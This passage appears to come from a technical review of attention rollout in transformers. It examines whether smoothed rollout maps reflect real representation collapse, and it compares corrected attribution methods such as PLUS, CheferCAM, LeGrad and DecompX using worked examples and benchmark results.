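Smoothing in a rollout map is a property of a matrix product that the user computes and the model never does. Rows that all look the same in a deep map therefore do not establish that the model has blended its tokens together. That blending is called representation collapse, and it occurs when the token vectors themselves converge. Near-uniform attention differs from both because it describes the attention matrix of a single layer.

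Representation collapse causes near-uniform attention. If all token vectors are identical, so are their queries and keys, and each token attends equally to every unmasked token (unless the model adds position information to the scores). But near-uniform attention doesn't imply collapse, because a head whose query matrix is zero attends equally however different the tokens are. The near-uniform attention that Abnar and Zuidema saw in their model's upper layers could therefore be a symptom of collapse, but attention plots alone can't show whether it is.

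Uniform attention without a mask preserves the differences between token vectors, because it adds the same vector to every token, whatever the matrices W_h are. In the rollout map, the same layer halves the difference between any two tokens' rows.

### Identical rows, opposite vectors

The clearest counterexample uses Rola's two tokens that attend only to each other, for which both rows of the rollout map are (½, ½). With a single head, the actual update is

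x_1′ = x_1 + W x_2 and x_2′ = x_2 + W x_1

If W is the identity, both new vectors are x_1 + x_2, so the tokens have collapsed. If W flips the sign, the new vectors are x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1, which point in opposite directions. The table shows what happens to the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), which start with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

| Attention | W | New vectors | Cosine | κ of rollout factor |
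|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the other token | I | (20, 0), (20, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Only to the other token | −I | (0, 2), (0, −2) | −1 | 0 |
| Even | I | (20, 1), (20, −1) | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Even | −I | (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 | 0.5 |

The same rollout factor can accompany complete collapse or the greatest possible separation. Repeating the sign-flipping layer doubles the vectors each time and keeps them opposite, while the map stays at (½, ½). The example also works without exact zeros in the attention weights, which softmax can't produce. If each token gives itself 1% of its attention, the new vectors are still exactly opposite, and κ is 0.01.

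Rollout's shares are correct here in the sense that each new vector contains equal lengths of x_1 and x_2. But two tokens can draw on the input in the same proportions and have very different vectors, because the proportions don't include signs.

### Sinks smooth the map but not the tokens

Attention sinks can produce a similar mismatch without a sign flip. Suppose every token attends only to the first token, whose value vector is zero. The attention rows are identical, so each layer halves the differences between the rows of the rollout map. But the head's output is zero, so the token vectors don't change. Information also doesn't move between tokens when every token attends only to itself, but in that case the attention matrix is the identity and κ is 1.

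*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) treats both patterns as ways of switching off communication between tokens. Heads that put at least 40% of their attention on the token itself make up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. Sinks are more common, which the paper explains by showing that they often need smaller weights.

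A head that keeps tokens from mixing can therefore also smooth the rollout map. Real attention sinks only partly prevent mixing, because their value vectors are usually short but not zero.

### What attention does on its own

The best-known theorem about representation collapse comes from Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*. They studied networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or MLPs. To measure how different the tokens are, they subtract the closest matrix with identical rows from the token matrix and take the size r of the remainder. One layer turns r into at most

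c r³, with c = 4βH/√d_k

where H is the number of heads, d_k is the dimension of the queries and keys, and β limits the size of the weight matrices. With c = 1, a remainder of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. This is what they mean by losing rank "doubly exponentially": the number of digits after the decimal point itself grows exponentially with depth.

Multiplying fixed matrices usually shrinks differences by a roughly constant factor per layer. Collapse is faster here because the attention scores depend on the differences between tokens. As the tokens become more alike, so do the rows of the next attention matrix, which then mixes the tokens more thoroughly.

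The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and initial remainder are small enough, although Dong and colleagues saw collapse more widely in experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the proof is deficient, or at least that its assumptions are incomplete. The conclusion that attention alone leads to collapse doesn't depend on the cubic rate, since later work proves that it happens at a slower, exponential rate.

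Residual connections change the result because they create a path that skips every attention layer and preserves the original differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues show that, with these connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the remainder at least as large as in the input, at any depth. But their simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention does nothing. Dong and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a tight lower bound. MLPs can also slow the collapse by enlarging the differences between tokens.

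To test this, they ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Without residual connections, all three networks collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs didn't seem to help, but trained MLPs in a network without residual connections receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so this result is weak evidence about their role in an intact model.

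They also trained three small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the points on a convex hull, then made predictions using only paths with a given number of attention steps. One-step paths reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. In a six-layer model, standard rollout gives 9% of the weight to one-step paths and 89% to paths with two or more steps. The models were not trained to use paths in isolation, so the accuracies are only a rough guide to what each path contributes, but they suggest that rollout puts most of its weight on the paths where mixing has destroyed the most information.

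### Masks and normalisation

Dong and colleagues assumed that every token could attend to every other. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) shows that attention alone still causes exponential collapse under a mask, as long as all tokens can attend to some common token, directly or through intermediate tokens. In a decoder, that common token is the first one. Local attention only slows the collapse, just as it only slows the smoothing of credit in the rollout map.

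They also correct Dong and colleagues' claim that normalisation can't prevent collapse, since the value matrix can absorb its effect. Normalisation divides each token's vector by a different number, and a value matrix shared by all tokens can't do that.

However, normalisation does not guarantee that tokens stay distinct. Wu and colleagues prove that tokens still collapse if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and no two tokens start with a negative cosine between them. For other value matrices, they give a counterexample with two tokens, no residual connection and a causal mask. Token 1 attends to itself, token 2 attends evenly to both, and the value matrix turns a vector (a, b) into (a, wa + b), with w greater than 1. After each layer, normalisation rescales both vectors to length 1.

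With w = 2, the vectors (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.866) no longer change. The value matrix leaves the first as it is and turns the second into (−0.5, −1.866). Averaging the two results for token 2 gives (−0.25, −0.433), and normalisation returns this to (−0.5, −0.866), so the two vectors stay 150 degrees apart at any depth. Yet after 12 layers, the product of the attention matrices assigns 99.98% of token 2's credit to token 1 and only 0.02% to token 2 itself.

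A more general theorem shows that suitable weights can keep the tokens from collapsing for a whole range of inputs, not just carefully chosen ones. In simulations, though, only a fairly small range of starting points led to such stable arrangements.

Wu and colleagues also tested versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. With attention alone, the tokens collapsed under all four masks they tried. Adding only normalisation kept the differences between tokens well above zero in randomly initialised models. In pretrained models, normalisation helped in combination with the other components.

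### Value matrices that undo uniform attention

The Súkeník paper gives a construction for layers that have both residual connections and normalisation. Every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. Let z_1, z_2 and so on be the normalised token vectors, and choose a value matrix W (including the output projection) such that

W z_1 = c z_1 and W z_i = c(z_i − z_(i−1)) for i > 1

where c is any positive number. Token 3 then receives

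⅓c[z_1 + (z_2 − z_1) + (z_3 − z_2)] = (c/3) z_3

The contributions from the other tokens cancel, and the update only lengthens token 3's vector. The same happens for every token in every layer, so every vector keeps its input direction. For the same attention, standard rollout leaves token 3 with just 0.8% of its own credit after 12 layers, as calculated earlier.

This proves that such matrices exist, but not that training finds them. The construction works only if the token vectors are linearly independent, so the text can't have more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. It also tailors W to one set of token vectors, but a trained model has to use the same W for every text. Súkeník and colleagues say it isn't realistic to expect a trained model to converge to this solution. They then prove a stronger version, in which each layer can also rotate the token vectors while preserving all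 the angles between them, but its value matrices depend on the input too.

### The case of DINOv2-L

DINOv2-L is a trained model that works well despite having a smoothed map. The rows of its rollout map are nearly identical, at least when averaged over images. If the model mixed its tokens as rollout assumes, every image patch would end up with almost the same vector. But the patch vectors support semantic segmentation (labeling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to) and depth estimation from a single image. Rola points out that neither would be possible if the patches had become interchangeable.

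Rola concludes that whatever keeps the vectors apart must lie in the parts that rollout leaves out: the value projections, the MLPs, normalisation, and the learned scaling that DINOv2 applies to its updates. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show which of these parts matter.

Segmentation can work well even when the patch vectors are quite similar, because a classifier can subtract a large component that all patches share and amplify small differences. The results therefore rule out complete collapse, but not high similarity.

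### When tokens do become more alike

Tokens in trained transformers often become somewhat more similar with depth. Wu and colleagues measured this in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The average absolute cosine between tokens rose through the layers, but the token matrices kept full rank, so no token's vector was an exact combination of the others.

*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports a similar trend in four newer and larger models, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B. The covariance between token vectors generally rises with depth, while their effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, falls or stays low. The trend is clearest in the late layers.

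Attention seems to be partly responsible for making tokens more alike. Súkeník and colleagues measured single attention steps in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. The value and output matrices tended to make tokens less alike, but attention's mixing slightly outweighed this on average. Replacing the models' attention with uniform attention raised the similarity considerably. In theory, a head can also make tokens less alike as its attention becomes more uniform, for example by copying them with a reversed sign. Few of the trained heads met the paper's sufficient condition for this, while about half met the condition for the opposite effect.

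These measurements exclude the MLPs and scale up each head's contribution to the size of the token vectors, so they don't give the change across a whole layer. But they make it hard to dismiss every smoothed map as an artefact. A smoothed map may sometimes coincide with real mixing, especially when attention is nearly uniform and the heads mostly copy their inputs.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that deep image transformers inevitably lose these differences. In their view, residual connections, MLPs and multiple heads only slow the loss, because they amplify the differences and the shared component equally. This can't be true for all weights, since the layer in the example with reversed signs removes the shared component and doubles the differences. Their practical evidence is stronger. Boosting the part of attention that preserves differences, or the differences themselves, improved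 several image models by up to 1.1%.

In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) reach the more moderate conclusion that token similarity increases in some cases but not inevitably, even in existing pretrained models. In their theory, the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the combined value and projection weights, which determine how those weights stretch, shrink or reverse particular directions.

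Token vectors can also be very similar before training. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) finds that, at initialisation, causal attention raises similarity in every layer, while the MLPs reduce it slightly. More similarity is not always harmful, either. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) describes heads that bring token vectors together in arrangements that help with the task.

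### Measuring the token vectors

Finding out whether a model has collapsed requires measuring its token vectors. *Force without transmission* (2026) does this in small language models that it deliberately drives into collapse. The models have 12 or 24 layers, with residual connections, MLPs and normalisation, so collapse is possible even in the full architecture. The paper counts a model as collapsed when the rank of its last block falls below 1.5. It checks separately that the attention weights haven't collapsed.

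Another direct measure is token alignment, which *KiteNorm* (2026) defines as the average correlation between token vectors. It is 1 when they all point the same way. The paper reports that other measures of collapse behave similarly in practice, but different measures can give different results. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, which suggests near-collapse, but the matrix they form has full rank. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

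A useful check would therefore be to subtract the average token vector in each layer and divide the size of what remains by the size of the original token matrix. In this example, the ratio is 0.10. Unlike the size of the remainder alone, the ratio doesn't change if all the vectors grow by the same factor. If κ falls towards zero while this ratio stays steady, the map has smoothed but the model hasn't. If both fall, the tokens may really have mixed, but an MLP that adds the same large vector to every token would also lower the ratio. Measuring the ratio before and after each attention block would show whether attention is responsible.

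## Whether corrected versions of rollout avoid the smoothing

Corrections to rollout change the product of layer matrices in different ways. Some replace ½(I + A) with a better matrix for each layer but still multiply the matrices together. Others skip the early layers or add the layers instead of multiplying them. A third group weights the attention by gradients or carries whole vectors through the model. Better layer matrices only slow the smoothing, and maps without this smoothing can still misrepresent how the model works.

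### Better layer matrices

Measured attention shares, weights based on vector length and ALTI's distance scores all change the entries of the layer matrix. But as long as the matrix's rows sum to one, each new row of the map is a weighted average of the old rows, so the convergence argument still applies.

For an attention share λ, the upper bound on κ after L layers is (1 − λ + λκ(A))^L. The table shows this bound for κ(A) = 0.5.

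| λ | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

With λ = 0.1, it takes about 135 layers to bring the bound as low as λ = 0.5 brings it in 24.

An upper bound can't show that a corrected map keeps its rows apart, but there is also a lower one. Let s be the average credit that tokens give themselves in the finished map. Every row must give token i at least as much as token i gives itself, minus κ. Adding this up over all n tokens, and using the fact that a row sums to one, gives

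κ ≥ s − 1/n

With the average mixing ratio measured in BERT-base, tokens keep at least 8% of their own credit after 12 layers, as calculated earlier, so κ is at least 0.07 in a 100-token text. The corrected map therefore can't smooth out completely, although its rows would still be very similar if κ were 0.07. With rollout's ratio, the minimum is only 0.03%, which is too little to ensure that κ is above zero.

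Taking vector lengths into account can slow the smoothing in another way. Suppose every token gives 0.8 of its attention to a separator and 0.2 to a word that no other token attends to. The rows overlap by 0.8, so κ(A) is 0.2. If the separator's vector is a tenth as long as the others, the contributions are 0.08 and 0.2, and both the word's share and κ(A) rise to 0.71. Even with the residual connection fixed at one half, the bound after 12 layers rises from 0.002 to 0.16, so most of the smoothing in standard rollout in this example comes from a token that contributes little.

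The GlobEnc experiments are the best evidence on individual corrections, because they put every version through the same multiplication. To correct the residual share alone, Modarressi and colleagues removed each token's attention to itself, rescaled its other weights to add up to the measured mixing ratio, and assigned the remainder to the token itself. This correction accounts for the rise from −0.24 to 0.19 on SST-2 in the earlier table. They did not report κ, so the improvement could come from rows that stay further apart or from a better common profile.

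### Skipping the early layers

The simplest way to shorten the product is to start it later. In a 24-layer model with κ(A) = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, starting after layer 12 raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.03. But the map then assigns credit to positions in layer 12, whose vectors already mix in information from other tokens, which is the problem rollout was meant to solve.

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, propose something different for image transformers. Their basic method, PLUS, treats the input of each layer in turn as if it were the input of the whole model, computes an attribution map from there, and adds up the maps:

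PLUS = M_1 + M_2 + … + M_L

M_l is the map that starts at layer l. SkipPLUS adds up only the maps that start in the second half of the model, which are M_7 to M_12 in a 12-layer model.

For methods that would otherwise use rollout, the sum takes the place of the product. Applied to plain attention, PLUS presumably just adds up the attention matrices of the layers. Rollout already contains this sum, since its paths with exactly one attention step contribute

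λ(1−λ)^(L−1) (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_L)

Over 12 layers, these paths carry 0.3% of the credit at λ = 0.5 but 38% at λ = 0.1. Adding up the layers therefore crudely approximates rollout with a realistic attention share. It also avoids the smoothing that multiplying them causes, because κ stays roughly the same when further layers are averaged in, if they resemble the existing ones.

Mehri and colleagues argue against the product partly because of "vanishing attributions", where multiplying small numbers leaves a map close to zero. ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero on ViT Base and did worse than random scores there, but they were competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc had the same problem on EVA Large but not on ViT Base.

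If the rows sum to one, the total attribution can't shrink, so attributions that vanish from the heat map have probably stayed on the CLS token, which the map doesn't show. All the attribution stays on CLS if ALTI's distance rule gives every image patch a score of zero. The map then fails because it shows too little mixing, which is the opposite of smoothing.

Their other reason is that early layers produce noisy maps. This noise would be especially harmful for rollout, because the early layers largely determine the common profile of a deep map. A sum doesn't give early layers this extra influence, and SkipPLUS leaves them out.

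Mehri and colleagues tested the methods on EVA Large and ViT Base, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and on a model that classifies bone X-rays. They removed or inserted patches in order of their scores and tracked the model's accuracy and the probability of the correct class. For the photographs, they also measured how well the maps picked out the object. PLUS and SkipPLUS generally improved the attention-based methods, including plain attention, GlobEnc and ALTI. They plot the scores on radar charts, which show the ranking more clearly than the size of the gains.

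PLUS differs from rollout mainly in how it combines the layers, while SkipPLUS differs from PLUS only in which layers it includes. SkipPLUS starts from the middle layer because that choice did well when the early layers were dropped one by one, so some of its advantage may not carry over to other models.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed the best-known gradient-weighted version of rollout in 2021. Later papers call it CheferCAM, GenAtt or Transformer-MM. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) cites Chefer and colleagues for the objection that rollout may not distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it, which can make its maps misleading. Gradients address this by measuring whether more attention to a token would raise or lower the score of a chosen class.

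Let G_h(i,j) be the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weight A_h(i,j). The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, replaces negative results with zero, and averages over the heads:

B_l = (1/H) Σ_h max(0, G_h A_h)

The multiplication inside the brackets is entry by entry. The method then updates the map with

R_l = R_(l−1) + B_l R_(l−1)

This is still a product of factors I + B_l, but their rows no longer have to sum to one. If all rows of B_l sum to b, rescaling the factor gives the familiar form with an attention share of λ = b/(1 + b). For example, a row sum of 0.1 gives λ ≈ 0.09. Gradient weighting can therefore slow the smoothing just by reducing attention's share, in addition to choosing better heads and tokens.

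The gradient also affects tokens unequally. In the last layer of a classifier that reads only the CLS vector, the attention of the other tokens can't change the class score. Their rows of B_L are zero, so this layer updates only the CLS row of the map. Standard rollout would average all the rows at this layer.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested gradients and multiplication across layers separately. It introduced a measure called SaCo, which sorts an image's pixels into ten groups by the scores an explanation gives them, replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For each pair of groups, the difference between their scores counts as positive if the higher-scored group had the larger effect, and as negative otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1,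 and random scores should get 0.

| Attention used | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers, multiplied | 0.25 | 0.46 |

These are averages over three image transformers on ImageNet. Gradients add about 0.20 in both rows, while multiplying across layers adds only 0.06 to 0.08. Rollout's score depends on the number of groups (0.34 with five, 0.20 with twenty), but the gradient-weighted version always scores well above it.

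The table separates the two changes, but adding gradients at once makes the map depend on the class, removes negative contributions, reweights the heads and alters the attention share. A fairer test of the smoothing argument would give plain rollout the same row sums as the gradient-weighted version. The table also has no version that adds up the layers, so it doesn't contradict the findings on PLUS.

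### Carrying vectors through the layers

DecompX, which the GlobEnc team published in 2023, splits every token's vector into parts that come from the individual input tokens and carries these parts through the layers, rather than reducing each layer to a table of shares. It then measures how much each part contributes to the model's output. DePass, described in the section on MLPs, does something similar for decoders.

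The sign-flipping example from the previous section shows why this can avoid the smoothing. The token vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), each token attends only to the other, and the layer subtracts what it copies. Suppose a classifier reads the second entry of the resulting vector.

| Token | Part from token 1 | Part from token 2 | Credit from the classifier | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (−10, 1) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
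| 2 | (−10, −1) | (10, −1) | −1, −1 | ½, ½ |

The rollout rows are identical, but the credits have opposite signs. After 12 such layers, the rollout rows are still (½, ½), while the credits are 2,048 for each part of token 1 and −2,048 for each part of token 2. The final step matters because each pair of parts is equally long, so comparing their lengths instead would give nearly the same answer as rollout.

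Rows can still converge when a method carries vectors. If rollout were exact for a model, the parts would mix in rollout's proportions, and the rows would converge because the model actually mixed its tokens that way. Like DePass, DecompX has to hold the attention weights fixed and choose a rule for splitting the MLPs' output.

Avoiding the product did not make the maps good in image models. Mehri and colleagues found that DecompX gave noisy maps when it started from the first layer and much better maps when it started later. DecompX combined with SkipPLUS came first in nearly all their tests, well ahead of DecompX alone. The exception was insertion on EVA Large, where it was only competitive. Smoothing therefore can't be the only problem with maps traced back to the first layer.

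### Perturbation tests on models with up to 48 layers

Bousselham and colleagues compared rollout with several alternatives on OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They blanked out up to 90% of each image and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. With a good map, removing the lowest-ranked regions first keeps accuracy high, while removing the highest-ranked regions first makes it fall quickly. Each cell gives the lowest-first score (higher is better), then the highest-first score (lower is better).

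| Model | Layers | Rollout | Last-layer attention | CheferCAM | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 44.4, 23.0 | 47.0, 20.2 | 47.9, 18.7 | 50.2, 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 40.5, 29.5 | 47.1, 23.5 | 49.7, 20.7 | 53.1, 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 49.4, 32.9 | 54.4, 29.3 | 56.6, 26.2 | 60.0, 19.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 48 | 38.4, 48.7 | 56.6, 31.3 | 58.0, 29.2 | 62.6, 21.3 |

LeGrad, the method the paper introduces, uses the gradients themselves as scores and averages them over the layers without multiplying.

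Rollout does worse than last-layer attention in all four models. In the 48-layer model, removing the patches that rollout ranks highest does less damage than removing the ones it ranks lowest, so reversing its ranking would improve it. The difference between the scores for these two removals stays between 24 and 27 points for last-layer attention across the four models, while for rollout it goes from 21 to 11 to 16 to −10.

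Rollout's breakdown in the deepest model fits the idea that a long product mostly reflects the early layers. But the models also differ in width and patch size, and rollout separates the patches better with 32 layers than with 24, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, rollout beats last-layer attention, scoring 53.1 and 20.1 compared with 45.6 and 24.0. That model has 12 layers, as does the one in the first row of the table, so the difference between their results must come from something other than depth, such as training.

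CheferCAM also multiplies matrices across all 48 layers without breaking down, so multiplication alone is not enough to ruin a map. Because CheferCAM changes several things at once, the comparison doesn't show which change protects it. CheferCAM still has some of rollout's other problems. Bousselham and colleagues note that last-layer attention often highlights a few background pixels, and that CheferCAM's maps have similar artefacts.

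### The August 2026 benchmark

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight image models, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images throughout. Rollout could be computed on only one model, ViT-B/16. One of the others is a convolutional network, which has no attention, and the remaining six lack the CLS token and global attention matrix that rollout needs.

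The table compares rollout with four of the other methods. Grad-CAM weights a late layer's features by their gradients, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and RISE measures how the output changes under thousands of random masks. AttnLRP passes the class score backwards through the layers using a separate rule for each operation. All the scores are for ViT-B/16, but the times for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and RISE are averages over the eight models.

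| Method | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.090 | 41 ms |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.025 | 0.926 | 57 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.013 | 1.939 | 27 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | −0.034 | 0.699 | 21 ms |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.089 | 0.186 | 670 ms |

The Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. The boxes are so large that a random pixel falls inside one 61% of the time, so rollout's 64% is barely better than chance. Two of the standard gradient methods also scored 64%.

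Rollout has the lowest Faithfulness Estimate of the 13 methods on this model. This measure compares a method's scores with the effect of hiding the corresponding pixels. The differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance across the eight models, and the test excluded rollout because it lacked results for most of the models. The low value suggests that rollout performs poorly here, but how poorly is uncertain.

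Rollout does best on Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this stability to its nearly flat maps. A map that was always uniform would be perfectly stable but show nothing. The scores also depend on the implementation. Grad-CAM's average score fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when they reran it with different code and 100 images.

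A flat map is consistent with a CLS row that has converged to a nearly uniform profile, but one flat row doesn't show that the rows are alike. Flatness also doesn't fully explain the poor scores, since RISE's maps are even flatter by the benchmark's measure (0.023, compared with 0.126 for rollout) but do better on both the Pointing Game and the Faithfulness Estimate.

The benchmark shows that plain rollout locates objects poorly in this model. It does not include CheferCAM, DecompX, or rollout with a measured λ, so it does not show how much a correction would help.

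### Disputes about the tests

Wu and colleagues found that random scores sometimes did as well as established methods, or better, on four common perturbation measures. In one photograph of a bird, removing the top-ranked 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from an established method or from random numbers. Blanking out so much of an image creates an input unlike the training images, so the drop may partly reflect the damage itself.

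Results also depend on the order in which pixels are removed. Integrated gradients scored best on the three measures that start by removing the highest-ranked pixels, and worst on the one that starts with the lowest-ranked. Mehri and colleagues found that random scores did poorly on tests that delete patches but well on tests that gradually insert them, because the model recognises the object from almost any selection of inserted patches.

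SaCo avoids cumulative removal, but it still replaces a tenth of the image at a time. Its rankings of images correlate only weakly with those of the older measures, at 0.18 to 0.22. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that SaCo measures something the others do not. The weak correlation also means that how well a method scores depends on which measure is used.

The August benchmark found that another standard measure, Faithfulness Correlation, could not separate the methods. Its average scores ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on ten architectures, but the two papers share several authors, so they aren't independent. *HiLRP* also warns that on datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the picture does extremely well in the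 Pointing Game, a localisation test, even though the blob doesn't depend on the image.

These objections cast more doubt on small differences than on large ones. They make it hard to tell whether CheferCAM or LeGrad is better, for example, but they don't easily explain why rollout's ranking in the 48-layer model does worse than the same ranking reversed, when the same test gives sensible results for last-layer attention.

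### The case for plain rollout

Plain rollout needs only the attention weights from one forward pass. It doesn't require gradients, value matrices or a target class, so it also works on encoders that produce features instead of a decision.

Speed is a weaker argument for rollout than it seems. In the August benchmark, rollout took longer per image than Grad-CAM, although the times are not strictly comparable because rollout's time comes from a single model. Like rollout, corrections based on vector lengths need only a forward pass. Modarressi and colleagues computed maps of 256 film-review sentences for all their weight-based and length-based variants in five seconds, while gradient-based maps of every layer took about two hours.

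A method that doesn't use a target class produces the same map whichever class is being explained. Bousselham and colleagues also tested rollout on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with known parts. Rollout scored 0.82 on a test that deletes parts of the bird, ahead of Grad-CAM's 0.68. On the test of whether the map responds to a change of target class, it scored 0, compared with 0.97 for LeGrad. ALTI and GlobEnc have the same limitation, so Mehri and colleagues left them out of a comparison on photographs that contain both a zebra and an elephant.

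Gradient methods can also work without a class, because they only need a single number to differentiate. For this number, *HiLRP* uses the similarity between an encoder's representations of an image and its mirror image. Plain rollout is therefore hardest to replace when a user has the attention weights but not the rest of the model.
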